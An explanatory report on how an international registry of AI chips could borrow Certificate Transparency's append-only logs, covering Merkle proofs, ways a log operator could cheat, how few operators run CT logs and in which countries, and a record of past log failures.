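# Who should run the logs of an international chip registry: operator diversity and jurisdiction

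## What does a log operator do, and what harm could it do?

An international chip registry would record which advanced AI chips exist, who holds them and where, with a new entry each time a chip changes hands. No such registry is in operation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a basic version in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, each chip would carry a unique identifier from the factory, and auditors would search the ledger for chips that had gone astray. Tracking chips from the factory is simpler because very few factories can make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the number able to work below 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen as of 2023. Ansari compares the registry to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of fissile material,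 and thinks engineers could build one without new fundamental research.

Governments might want a chip registry because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of these chips, so a count of chips gives a rough idea of what a company or a rival state could train. A government with export controls could also use the registry to learn whether a chip it allowed to go to one buyer has ended up with another. A more ambitious use is to check compliance with a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider an agreement between the United States and China, and argue that tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. But Sastry and colleagues want governments to work out beforehand what corrupt or oppressive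 officials could do with such a record.

Rival states are unlikely to trust a ledger that one of them can edit. Certificate Transparency (CT) deals with a similar problem on the web. A website certificate is a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a server belongs to, say, a particular bank. A wrongly issued certificate lets an impostor pose as the bank. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed recording every certificate in public logs, and major browsers now require this. A log is a list that its operator, the organisation that runs it and holds its signing key, can only add to. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) notes that such logs could hold any kind of data, given some rule about what may enter. This section applies the idea to chips, which nobody has yet done in practice.

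### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a Dutch distributor sells one AI chip, serial number 4417, to a data-centre company in Chile. The distributor signs a short record of the serial number, seller, buyer, address and date, and sends it to the operator. The operator checks that the record comes from somebody entitled to submit one. In CT, the operator rejects any certificate that does not trace back to a certificate authority on the log's list, which keeps out junk and ties each entry to an accountable party. A chip log would presumably have a list of registered makers and dealers instead.

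If the record passes, the operator sends back a receipt, which is a signed and dated promise that the record is in the log or soon will be. In CT, this receipt is called a signed certificate timestamp. The distributor passes the receipt on with the chip, and the buyer shows it to the relying party, which is whoever refuses to act without valid receipts. On the web the relying party is the browser, while for chips it might be a customs office, or a chip maker that withholds software updates from unregistered hardware.

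The promise has a deadline, conventionally 24 hours in the older CT logs (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Aas was writing for Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs. Before the deadline, the operator adds the record to the log's Merkle tree, a structure of hashes, and signs a new tree head. The tree head consists of the time, the number of records so far and a single hash that depends on all of them.

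Monitors then check the log. A monitor is any party that fetches the newest tree head, verifies the operator's signature, downloads every new record, rebuilds the tree and confirms that the result matches the hash the operator signed. It can also look for records it cares about. A Dutch export official might search for chips leaving the Netherlands, and an inspector might search for chips registered at an address they plan to visit next week.

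### The two proofs

A hash function turns any data, long or short, into a fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes in the original CT design). Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. To build a Merkle tree, the operator hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, hashes those in pairs again, and carries on until one hash remains, the root. Here is a log of eight records, with chip 4417 as the seventh:

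```
                    root
                /          \
           h1234            h5678
          /     \          /     \
       h12      h34      h56      h78
      /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
     h1  h2   h3  h4   h5  h6   h7  h8
```

h78 is the hash of h7 and h8 together, and so on upwards. If anyone altered record 3, then h3 would change, and with it h34, h1234 and the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree without revealing the other records. The Chilean buyer has record 7 and the signed tree head, and the operator supplies the hashes h8, h56 and h1234. The buyer hashes the record to get h7, then hashes h7 with h8 to get h78, h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If that root matches the one in the tree head, record 7 is in the log. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for a log of a billion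 records needs at most 30 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with everything that was in a shorter one. Suppose a monitor kept yesterday's tree head, from when the log held six records and the root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor recomputes yesterday's root from the first two and today's root from all three, and both must match. If the operator had changed record 3 overnight, it would need one value of h1234 to reproduce the old root and a different value to reproduce the new one, but the proof contains only one value of h1234.

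Anyone who kept an earlier tree head can detect rewritten entries by asking for a consistency proof. If nobody does this, the operator can change entries unnoticed. If every record carries its seller's signature, the operator also cannot invent a sale by a distributor whose key it does not have.

### What a dishonest or compelled operator can do

An operator can refuse a record. The distributor submits the transfer of chip 4417 and gets an error or no answer. CT's rules let an operator temporarily reject valid submissions to protect itself from overload, so an operator could give overload as an excuse, and a refusal leaves no signed evidence. A state that controlled the only log could refuse to record a rival's lawful purchases, and relying parties would then treat those chips as contraband.

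The operator can also issue a receipt for a record that it never publishes. The relying party sees a valid signature and lets the chip through, while monitors find no trace of the transfer. Even with an honest operator, Laurie and colleagues calculate in the revised specification, a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the permitted publishing delay before anyone can audit it, or two days at the usual setting. With a dishonest operator, the gap lasts until somebody who has seen the receipt asks for an inclusion proof and the operator cannot produce one. The receipt then becomes evidence against the operator. Newer CT logs add the record before issuing the receipt, and Aas expects this to avoid one of the more common ways logs have failed to publish records on time. That helps honest operators who fall behind, but it does little about dishonest ones, since whoever holds the key can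 still sign a receipt for anything.

Split views, in which the operator shows different versions of its log to different people, are harder to catch. Suppose chip 4417 later moves to a secret laboratory. The operator shows the chip maker a log that includes the move, so that the maker will service the chip there, and shows foreign inspectors a log in which the chip never left Chile. Each version is a valid Merkle tree, and every proof checks out. The fraud comes to light only if the chip maker and the inspectors compare tree heads. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues wrote that Merkle trees removed the need to trust logs blindly because people could compare roots. But the revised specification says that a split view can defeat the auditing it describes, and concludes that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. For a registry between states that distrust each other, this seems the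 most serious weakness of a single unsupervised log.

An operator can do harm simply by going offline. New transfers then get no receipts, and nobody can fetch records or proofs from the log. Monitors with full copies still have the history, but they can't add to it because they lack the signing key.

Finally, an operator can disclose confidential entries, such as who holds how many AI chips and at which addresses. CT doesn't have this problem because its logs are public, and its rules discourage operators from putting any conditions on access. Lookups are sensitive as well, because an inspector who asks the operator for an inclusion proof for chip 4417 reveals that this chip is under suspicion.

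Designers can limit the damage by putting hashes in the log and keeping the records elsewhere. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, did this for a service that looks up encryption keys by email address, and found that ordinary hashes were not enough, since an attacker can hash a long list of likely addresses and look for matches. Serial numbers would be at least as easy to guess. Valsorda instead used a verifiable random function, a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. Because the log holds only hashes, monitors depend on somebody to show them the records, and they cannot tell a lost record from one the keeper is hiding.

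### A record is not a location

A log can prove that somebody recorded chip 4417 as being in Chile, but not that the chip is there. Certificate Transparency (CT) logs don't detect bad certificates either, and rely on interested parties to read them. But a bank has good reason to watch for certificates in its own name and can recognise a false one at once. If the distributor and the buyer of a chip agree to file a false address, there may be no third party who both reads the log and knows the address is false. The log still provides a signed, dated statement that neither of them can later withdraw.

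Ansari treats location tracking as a separate mechanism from the registry. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A software version looks feasible in the near term, but one that could withstand serious tampering needs more research. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position. Their low-technology alternative is to send inspectors to count chips and install cameras, which could begin immediately if states let the inspectors in.

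### Separate logs, or one log with witnesses

CT relies on several logs, each with its own operator and contents, and browsers commonly require receipts from at least two. The revised specification gives two main reasons for using more than one. A certificate authority that wants to hide a bad certificate has to corrupt more than one operator, and if browsers stop trusting one log, the certificate still has a good receipt from another.

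The alternative is one shared log that witnesses countersign. A witness stores only the last tree head it signed. When the operator produces a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof and countersigns if the new log extends the old. Instead of a receipt, relying parties then ask for an inclusion proof against a tree head with enough countersignatures. Valsorda's key service requires countersignatures from any two of its three witnesses, and collecting them adds less than a second. The threshold, or number of countersignatures a chip registry should require, depends on who might collude with whom.

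Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses do not check the contents of a log, so a witness would countersign false chip transfers as readily as true ones. One countersignature is also weak evidence against a split view. A participant on the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, explained that it means only that nobody has shown this witness a second version, and that several independent witnesses are needed to convince a user. Having many witnesses does not make them independent. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but counts them as one unit for purposes of reputation because a single team, TrustFabric at Google, operates the network.

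Applied to chips, the designs have different weak points:

| Misdeed | Several separate logs | One log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a record | The seller goes to another log | The seller has nowhere else to go, and witnesses cannot help |
| Receipt without publication | The record still appears in the other logs, unless their operators collude | Relying parties want an inclusion proof, so a bare promise is worthless |
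| Split view | Each log can do it, but the other logs expose the gap unless they join in | Enough witnesses have to collude with the operator |
| Going offline | The other logs carry on | New entries stop, and the history survives only if somebody kept a copy |
| Disclosure | Every log that holds the record can leak it | The operator and anyone with a full copy can leak it, but witnesses see only hashes |

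A registry could combine them by running several logs and having witnesses countersign each one.

The web is moving towards countersigning, mainly to save space. Quantum-resistant signatures are far larger than today's, and a certificate with two receipts has to carry several. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparison of 2,420 bytes against 64. Under this draft standard, each certificate authority logs the certificates it issues, and outside cosigners check that the log only grows. Some cosigners also keep full copies. Google (2026) has chosen this approach for quantum-resistant certificates in Chrome. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that applications to run test cosigners would open in July 2026, but only to organisations that already run a certificate authority or a CT log included in Chrome.

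## How few organisations run Certificate Transparency, and in which countries?

Eight organisations ran the Certificate Transparency (CT) logs that Chrome trusted in October 2025, and at least half are American. A chip registry that rival states were meant to trust would need its operators spread more widely across countries. CT's record gives some idea of how many organisations volunteer to run logs and how independent they are of one another.

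### From five operators to eight

Korzhitskii and Carlsson took hourly snapshots of the logs from November 2018 onwards for *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (2020). Their snapshot of 8 October 2019 covers 57 logs, but only five operators ran the trusted ones: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Google had approved the Let's Encrypt logs only the day before. The logs that Google tracked grew from about 3 billion entries to more than 7.5 billion during 2019. Korzhitskii and Carlsson doubted whether five operators gave the system enough redundancy.

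Korzhitskii and Carlsson also found 15 different lists of accepted certificate authorities across the 57 logs. One trusted DigiCert log accepted little more than a quarter of the root certificates that Apple trusted. The number of logs is therefore a poor guide to how many a given submitter can use. A chip registry would have the same problem if, for example, Chinese dealers could register with only one of its logs.

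Three Chinese organisations, CNNIC, GDCA and SHECA, had also run five logs between them, all of which Google had rejected or retired. By October 2019 all five were offline or had an expired website certificate.

Progress after that was slow, partly because the older kind of log was hard to run. Some time after May 2024, Cloudflare counted only six operators, including itself, and thought that losing one or two logs would be enough to destabilise CT. The sixth was presumably TrustAsia, a Chinese certificate authority. Hou (2025) reported a large increase in traffic to TrustAsia's log from February 2025 in *TrustAsia log2025a Performance optimization and problem investigation*.

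Browsers then began to accept static logs, which serve their contents as ordinary files and need much less infrastructure, and two small new operators took advantage of this. Geomys, a firm that maintains open-source software, announced its Tuscolo log in May 2025 and runs it for about $10,000 a year. IPng Networks, where three named people run the logs, followed in July. In October, Acer (2025) ended the talk *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* by thanking eight operators: the original five plus TrustAsia, Geomys and IPng Networks.

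All eight were still running logs in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare had also submitted a set of static logs called Raio. In *Static CT Logs*, a discussion started by Suvorov (2026), a Cloudflare engineer said that these logs had been unavailable at times for unexplained reasons and that Chrome had moved them to "rejected" for the time being. Cloudflare plans to submit a new set, and its older Nimbus logs stayed in use. Let's Encrypt closed its older logs, as Aas had announced, leaving only static ones.

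For some certificates, far fewer than eight operators have been available. Operators divide their logs into shards that each accept certificates expiring in a fixed period. Before anyone issues certificates that expire in the next period, operators have to open new shards and browsers have to approve them. *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) went out in May 2025 and set a deadline of 1 August. On 7 November, about three weeks before authorities could start issuing certificates that expired in 2027, Chrome had usable 2027 shards from only two operators, Sectigo and Geomys, and Apple had them only from Sectigo. Rob Stradling of Sectigo pointed out that some TrustAsia and Let's Encrypt shards for 2026 ran one to three weeks into 2027 and could serve as a stopgap. Apple then confirmed that shards from six more operators would be usable in time, but DigiCert's were still missing from its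 list in mid-December.

### Where the eight operators are

In the table, an asterisk marks general knowledge about a company, and a dash marks something unconfirmed.

| Operator | Legal seat | Country of ownership | Servers or host | Log software | Kind of funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States* | United States* | Addresses labelled "us1" and "eu1"; actual sites – | Trillian (its own) | Own revenue* |
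| Cloudflare | United States* | United States* | Nimbus –; Raio on Cloudflare's own platform | Nimbus –; Raio on Azul (its own) | Own revenue* |
| DigiCert | United States* | United States* | – | – | Certificate business* |
| Sectigo | United Kingdom* | United States* | Own data centre in Manchester, with Cloudflare in front | – | Certificate business* |
| Let's Encrypt | United States* | None (non-profit)* | – | Sunlight | Sponsors and donors |
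| TrustAsia | China | – | Data centre at an unnamed site, behind an outside delivery network | Trillian for its older-style logs; static logs – | Certificate business* |
| Geomys | – | – | One server in a Digital Realty building in London | Sunlight | Own money, from software companies' retainers |
| IPng Networks | Switzerland | – | NTT building in Rümlang, near Zurich | Sunlight and TesseraCT | – |

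TrustAsia is the only operator from a state that the United States treats as a rival. TrustAsia (2025) traces the company back to 2013 and lists licences from China's cryptography regulator and its industry ministry. The licences show which government TrustAsia answers to, but not that the ministry could dictate what goes into the log.

A "bloc" here is a group of operators that one state could compel or strongly influence, directly or through allies. Counting Sectigo by its owner, five of the eight operators belong to an American bloc, and so did all five operators in the 2020 study. The eight operators form 28 possible pairs, ten of which are wholly inside that bloc. These figures are generous to CT because they leave out Geomys and ignore American allies.

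Moving the servers would do little to change this. *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements* (方, 2026) prompted a search of log records, in which the address of Google's Argon log contains "us1" and the address of its Xenon log contains "eu1". Even if Xenon runs in Europe, Google holds the signing keys for both.

The operators also depend on one another and on the same suppliers, which a list of their names does not show. When Sectigo's Elephant log faltered in March 2026, Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)*, used a Cloudflare dashboard showing the failed requests to trace the problem to Sectigo's Manchester data centre. Sectigo's log traffic therefore passes through the network of Cloudflare, which also operates logs. Cloudflare could not forge Sectigo's signatures from that position, but a fault or a court order at Cloudflare might well make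 both operators' logs harder to reach.

Geomys relies on a small company, Port 179 LTD, to host its server (Valsorda, 2025, *The Tuscolo Static CT log*). IPng Networks keeps its machines in Switzerland (van Pelt, 2025, *Introducing Static CT Log*), in a building that belongs to NTT, a Japanese company. In both cases, the operator and the company housing its machines could receive orders from different governments.

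The logs' software is more concentrated than their ownership. Let's Encrypt, Geomys and IPng Networks all run Sunlight, which Filippo Valsorda of Geomys designed and Let's Encrypt paid to develop. IPng Networks also runs a second log on TesseraCT, which comes from Google's TrustFabric team. Yang's (2025) incident report, *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate*, shows that TrustAsia's log for 2027 runs on Trillian, Google's older software. The Chinese operator's log and one of the Swiss logs therefore both rely on code from Google's programmers. Anyone can inspect that code, and Google can't sign anything with TrustAsia's key, but a shared bug could stop logs in several countries on the same day.

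Separate log lists add some national variety outside this group of eight. Firefox and Edge use Chrome's list, according to agwa.name, while Apple has its own. The Russian company Yandex also has its own list, and its *Certificate Transparency policy* describes how operators can apply. In China, ZoTrus' *List of the ZT Browser trusted SM2 certificate transparency log system* listed three usable logs in November 2024 for certificates that use SM2, the country's own signature standard. Separate lists would be of little use to a chip registry if each state accepted only the logs on its own list, because the registry is meant to give rivals the same records.

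### What Chrome counts as two operators

Most certificates carry their receipts inside them. For these, Chrome makes the following checks:

1. At least one receipt must come from a log that is in good standing when the browser looks.
2. The certificate must have receipts from enough different logs. Two will do if it lasts 180 days or less, and a longer-lived one needs three. A retired log still counts here if it issued the receipt before its retirement.
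3. At least two of those receipts must come from different operators, which means operators with separate entries in Chrome's log list.

Chrome refuses a 90-day certificate whose only receipts come from Google's Argon and Xenon logs, because both logs have the same operator. If the certificate authority replaces the Xenon receipt with one from Sectigo's Tiger log, the certificate passes. A 200-day certificate needs a third receipt but not a third operator, so receipts from Argon, Xenon and Tiger are enough. If a log's operator changes, Chrome counts the one that ran the log when it issued the receipt, so old certificates keep working.

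Chrome relies partly on operators' word that they are separate organisations. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new applicant asserts that it is organisationally independent of every existing operator, and must tell Chrome if that changes. Operators have a reason to be truthful because Chrome can remove a log at any time. Chrome requires a certificate to have receipts from different operators, but those operators can be in the same country. Receipts from Google and Cloudflare satisfy this rule, although both companies are American, and a certificate gets no extra credit for receipts from operators in different countries, such as DigiCert and TrustAsia.

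This seems reasonable given what Chrome wanted from the rule. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, justified having several operators as protection against an incident that affects all of one operator's logs, or against one operator deciding to stop running logs. Two American companies can provide that protection, but they offer much less against an order from the American government, which would be a central worry for a chip registry.

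Chrome's earlier rule was narrower still, because it required the use of one particular operator, Google. From 2015, extended validation certificates, the strictest grade, needed one receipt from a Google log and another from a log that Google did not run. Chrome extended compulsory logging to all new certificates in 2018. O'Brien explained that Chrome required a Google log because, in CT's early days, nobody knew how reliably logs would run once browsers depended on them. Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*, adds that there were few operators to choose from, and that several of them could have colluded to hide a certificate. Because every certificate needed a Google receipt, Google's own log should still have held a copy.

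The requirement ended for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. By then Chrome could update its log list quickly, and logs had become more reliable. Chrome had also been developing receipt auditing since March 2021, which checks whether the certificates browsers encounter appear in the logs that issued receipts for them. Ristić thought that ending the requirement removed Google's logs as a single point of failure "at least in theory", but that in practice CT still needed more operators.

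Chrome had to take care when removing its requirement for a Google receipt, because older versions would still have rejected certificates without one. O'Brien explained that Chrome had set those versions to stop enforcing CT altogether shortly before the change. A chip registry might face a similar problem if it built one state's operator into the rules of customs systems or chip firmware, which would probably be harder to update than a browser.

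When Chrome first admitted static logs, it also required variety in the type of log, by making every certificate keep at least one receipt from an older-style log. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, gave as one reason the risk that the new and relatively untested software might fail in several logs at once. The three operators whose static logs Chrome had approved by then used only two pieces of software between them. Chrome's current policy no longer requires the older-style receipt. A chip registry could require variety in countries the same way, by recording each operator's country in its log list and demanding receipts from operators in two different countries, although it would still have to decide how to treat a company like Sectigo.

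### Which logs certificate authorities use

Certificate authorities can choose among eight operators but do not necessarily use all of them. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) counts the receipts inside certificates issued each day, by log and by certificate authority. This measures use better than the growth of each log does, because people also copy certificates from one log into another. An AI model wrote the dashboard and Valsorda had not read the code, but the two authorities that described their own submissions gave accounts that fit its results.

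In April 2026 Let's Encrypt was the only authority that spread its certificates evenly across the usable logs, and since 27 March it had preferred static ones. The other large authorities had narrower habits:

| Certificate authority | Logs it used |
|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | A mix of older-style logs |
| Sectigo | Google's Argon and its own Tiger |
| GoDaddy | Google's Argon, two DigiCert logs and Cloudflare's Nimbus |
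| DigiCert | Google's logs and its own |

The usual receipts for certificates from Sectigo, GoDaddy and DigiCert all came from the American bloc. Sectigo and DigiCert also supplied some of the receipts for their own certificates. Chrome allows this because the issuer and Google count as two operators. But if a Sectigo certificate has one receipt from Sectigo's own log, Tiger, and one from Google's Argon, only one outside organisation vouches that the certificate is on the record. Similarly, a chip manufacturer could run a log and register its own sales there. A registry could easily prevent this by not counting receipts from a company that is a party to the transfer.

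Habit explains much of the pattern. Four years after Chrome stopped requiring a receipt from a Google log, Freddy Zhang of Google Trust Services told Valsorda that its submission software still needed updating to reflect the change. Sectigo's staff set its list of logs by hand and typically changed it only when a log was down or performing poorly. Neither company mentioned distrust of the smaller operators in its reply.

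Unused operators still have some value as spares. If Google's logs disappeared, Sectigo could edit its list to use Cloudflare or IPng Networks instead, if they could handle the extra load. However, Valsorda calls the list of operators "uncomfortably short" in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*. Spares also don't help certificates that authorities have already issued, because those certificates' receipts come from the logs the authorities used at the time.

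Concentrating use on a few logs has also made monitoring harder. John Schanck reported that Mozilla's system for telling Firefox about revoked certificates was struggling to keep up with Google's Xenon, two TrustAsia logs and both DigiCert logs. Certificates with receipts only from these logs reached the system slowly, if at all. Schanck wanted certificate authorities to use static logs more, because they are much easier to follow.

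Some authorities were working on this by the spring of 2026. Google Trust Services planned to begin submitting to static logs in the second half of the year, and was redesigning its submission software with Let's Encrypt so that other authorities could use it. At Sectigo, Stradling was building a tool to track the usable logs and collect a suitable set of receipts for each certificate. By default, it would require one receipt from an older-style log, because Apple still required one, and would prefer one from a static log. Stradling did not mention a setting for country.

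## Why have logs failed, and what happens to their records?

Certificate Transparency (CT) logs have mostly failed because of software faults, overloaded databases and slow responses by their operators. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter, counted 23 failures between 2016 and October 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. One of the 23 was a security compromise and four had no known cause. Ayer attributed none of them to a state or to collusion between operators.

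| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts for certificates that never entered the log | 6 | 6 |
| Certificates added after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outages lasting several days | 5 | 3 |
| Tree heads that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry that did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised signing key | 1 | 1 |

After issuing a receipt for a certificate, a log must add the certificate within a deadline called the maximum merge delay. Chrome limits this delay to one minute for static logs, while older logs usually have 24 hours.

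Many of the failures resulted from the older practice of issuing receipts first and adding certificates later. If certificates arrive faster than the software can add them, the queue grows until the operator misses the deadline. If a fault wipes part of the queue, the operator has signed promises it can't keep. Ayer blamed this practice for six failures and suspected it in the four unexplained ones.

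Unsuitable storage, mostly databases, accounted for another six failures. Operators never need to change or delete an entry, so plain files would be enough, and databases can take a long time to repair. In 2023 a very slow recovery kept three logs down for weeks. Of the remaining seven failures, two came from configuration mistakes, two from cosmic rays, and one each from manual administration, an operator's lack of resources and the security compromise.

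Ayer thinks three changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures: storing the new tree head before issuing a receipt, keeping entries in plain files, and using software that detects reused keys or two programs connected to the same log. Static logs generally work this way, but they have had other faults. In July 2025, Cloudflare withdrew its first application for the Raio logs because one of them was missing data (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). In September, IPng retired a two-week-old shard because a bug in TesseraCT had put incorrect data into its tree.

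A log can fail because of a single wrong bit. On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter computed a root hash from the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a DigiCert log, and it did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes how he traced the mismatch to one entry, then flipped each bit of that entry's hash in turn until one version fitted the tree. A hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped the bit before DigiCert signed the tree head. DigiCert could not repair the log, because that would have required either a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody can compute, or a new tree head that contradicted the one it had already published.

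### Why the lack of known attacks is weak evidence

Nobody has publicly caught a state tampering with a CT log in about ten years. That is mildly reassuring, but the record of failures includes only what outsiders could see. According to transparency.dev's *And that's a wrap*, Ayer's talk drew on failures that Ayer had detected as a monitor. An operator that quietly refused certain certificates would leave no signed evidence, so its refusals would probably be missing from the record.

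Split views are also hard to rule out. Chrome tests whether each log looks the same from every point of view, but monitors have no dependable way to compare tree heads among themselves. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, a discussion begun by Valsorda (2026), Ayer wrote that a malicious operator could put a new timestamp on an old tree head, and that "only gossip can help", meaning that monitors and browsers tell one another which tree heads they have seen. Google publishes a feed of tree heads, but Ayer did not consider it reliable enough for this.

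Even when monitors see something wrong, they may not be able to tell what happened. *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* (Ayer, May 2026) described entries whose timestamps implied that an operator had missed its deadline. The operator replied that it had never sent receipts for those entries, in which case it might not have broken Chrome's rule. The timestamps were public, but only the operator and the submitters could know whether receipts had been sent.

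An attack could also look like an accident. Two of the configuration mistakes that Ayer lists, one in 2016 and one in 2020, happened when operators set up test logs carelessly. Both led to contradictory tree heads, which a monitor would also find if it caught an operator showing a split view.

States may have had little reason to attack CT. To impersonate a bank, a spy agency would need a false certificate and receipts from two operators, and the certificate might attract attention as soon as anyone used it. Hiding several thousand AI chips from a treaty partner could be worth much more. CT's record is therefore weak evidence of how often states would tamper with a chip registry. It is better evidence about ordinary breakdowns, which CT has had more than twice a year.

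### The key that DigiCert may have lost

The only security compromise on Ayer's list happened in May 2020. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, reported for DigiCert that an intruder had got into the system that managed the servers of its Log Server 2. The intruder used a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, DigiCert's software for configuring those servers. DigiCert had left the Salt controller open to the internet because its hosting company offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

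The intruder could have used the controller to request the log's signing key. Rowley doubted this had happened, since the intruder was openly running other services on the machines and did not seem to realise that the key was accessible. But DigiCert had no proof either way, so it assumed the intruder had the key and stopped accepting certificates. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) told customers that its three other logs ran on completely separate infrastructure.

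Anybody with the key could sign receipts, with any date they chose, for certificates that were never in the log. Chrome responded much as it does to other failures, although this sounds worse than a database fault. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior" and so treats nearly every incident as if it were intentional. Chrome can be this strict because it requires receipts from several logs, so losing one does little damage. If it made exceptions for accidents, dishonest operators could claim that their misbehavior was accidental.

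The same rule could suit a chip registry shared by rival states. The registry could drop a Chinese or American log for producing contradictory output without anyone having to accuse a government of ordering it. But a government that suspected sabotage would probably keep asking questions even after the registry had enough evidence to drop the log. In the public discussion of the DigiCert break-in, Matt Palmer asked whether the people who built Log Server 2 had worked on DigiCert's other systems. Others objected that this was a search for someone to blame, and O'Brien cut the questioning short because Chrome already had what it needed for a decision.

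Chrome had to choose between retiring the log and rejecting it. The main states that Chrome defines for logs already in use are as follows:

| State | New receipts | Receipts already inside certificates | Operator's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | Count | Count | Accept certificates and keep the log available |
| Read-only | The operator issues none | Count | Keep the log available |
| Retired | Do not count | Count only towards the required number of receipts and operators | None |
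| Rejected | Do not count | Do not count | None |

Chrome rejects logs that fail their trial period and logs whose certificates have all expired, so rejection is not a harsher punishment than retirement, despite its name. If Chrome had rejected Log Server 2 in 2020, millions of valid certificates would have stopped working because Chrome would no longer have counted one of their receipts. Chrome retired the log instead, and none of the certificates with a receipt from it broke, because each also had a receipt from a log in good standing.

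Chrome set the cut-off at the time the log stopped accepting certificates on 4 May, although the break-in had happened on 2 May. Corey Bonnell asked about the gap, and O'Brien answered that an earlier date would have broken certificates without protecting anyone. Once a log is retired, only the receipt from a log in good standing provides protection. Ayer wrote in 2021 that the rule on the number of receipts exists only to make certificate authorities include spare receipts in case a log fails. A forged receipt from Log Server 2 could therefore still count toward the required number.

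This compromise would be risky for chips. Suppose customs offices demand one receipt from an American operator and one from a Chinese operator, and a thief steals the Chinese operator's key. If old Chinese receipts still count, the thief can forge one with an old date and needs only the American operator's help to pass off a false transfer. Chrome accepts this weakness because replacing a receipt inside a certificate requires reissuing the certificate. It is stricter about receipts that a website sends separately, which must all come from logs in good standing. Chip owners would presumably keep their receipts in ordinary files, so a registry could use the stricter rule and give them a few months to get replacements.

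### Four overloaded logs at one company

DigiCert lost four more logs in 2025, this time because they were overloaded. Two were from the Nessie and Yeti series, which ran on DigiCert's own software, and the other two were from the Wyvern and Sphinx series, which ran on Google's Trillian.

DigiCert's logs began to slow down in early March, according to the company's account in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025). Google emailed DigiCert on 17 March about missed deadlines. The email took most of a day to reach the engineers, who checked and reported no major problem. Around 19 March, submissions of finished certificates rose threefold at Nessie, ninefold at Sphinx and twelvefold at Wyvern. DigiCert said only that "someone" was submitting large numbers of these certificates to Wyvern and Sphinx, where it had set no limit. Nessie's disks could perform 10,000 operations a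 second, about half of what the log needed.

DigiCert's monitoring system sent alerts about Nessie between 20 and 30 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and confusion about who was responsible. By then Nessie had dropped some certificates for which it had issued receipts. Chrome's receipt auditing caught several of these, and DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* that Chrome would retire the log on 15 April. Chrome retired the Wyvern and Sphinx shards a day earlier, after the same audits kept finding certificates missing from them.

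Yeti already held 1.25 billion entries, and DigiCert had tested its software only up to a billion. Both DigiCert and Chrome wanted to close the log, but it was DigiCert's last one for certificates expiring in the first half of 2025. A replacement would have needed around 100 days of monitoring and rollout, so they kept Yeti running.

Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*, and a colleague, Rick Roos, reported that in late April monitors' downloads were using so much disk capacity that DigiCert's Yeti2025 log could not add new entries. Monitors also fell behind. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan described a backlog of about 100 million entries, with 70 entries arriving per second when about 120 were needed to keep up.

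DigiCert stopped accepting certificates and added twelve database machines, which took about two days instead of the expected twelve. Chrome normally expects 99% availability from logs, but it did not object to this pause or to DigiCert's reopening of the log on 2 May. In April, O'Brien had advised operators to stop taking submissions as soon as a log malfunctions, since a temporary refusal does much less harm than a broken promise. The repair did not last, and in July Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that Yeti had "unrecoverable errors" and that Chrome would retire it.

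Running two kinds of software did not protect DigiCert from these failures, because it had underestimated the load on both and had been slow to respond. The certificates kept working because they also had receipts from other operators. This is a good reason for a chip registry to have several operators even if no state ever interferes, since two logs run by one national agency could easily fail in the same month.

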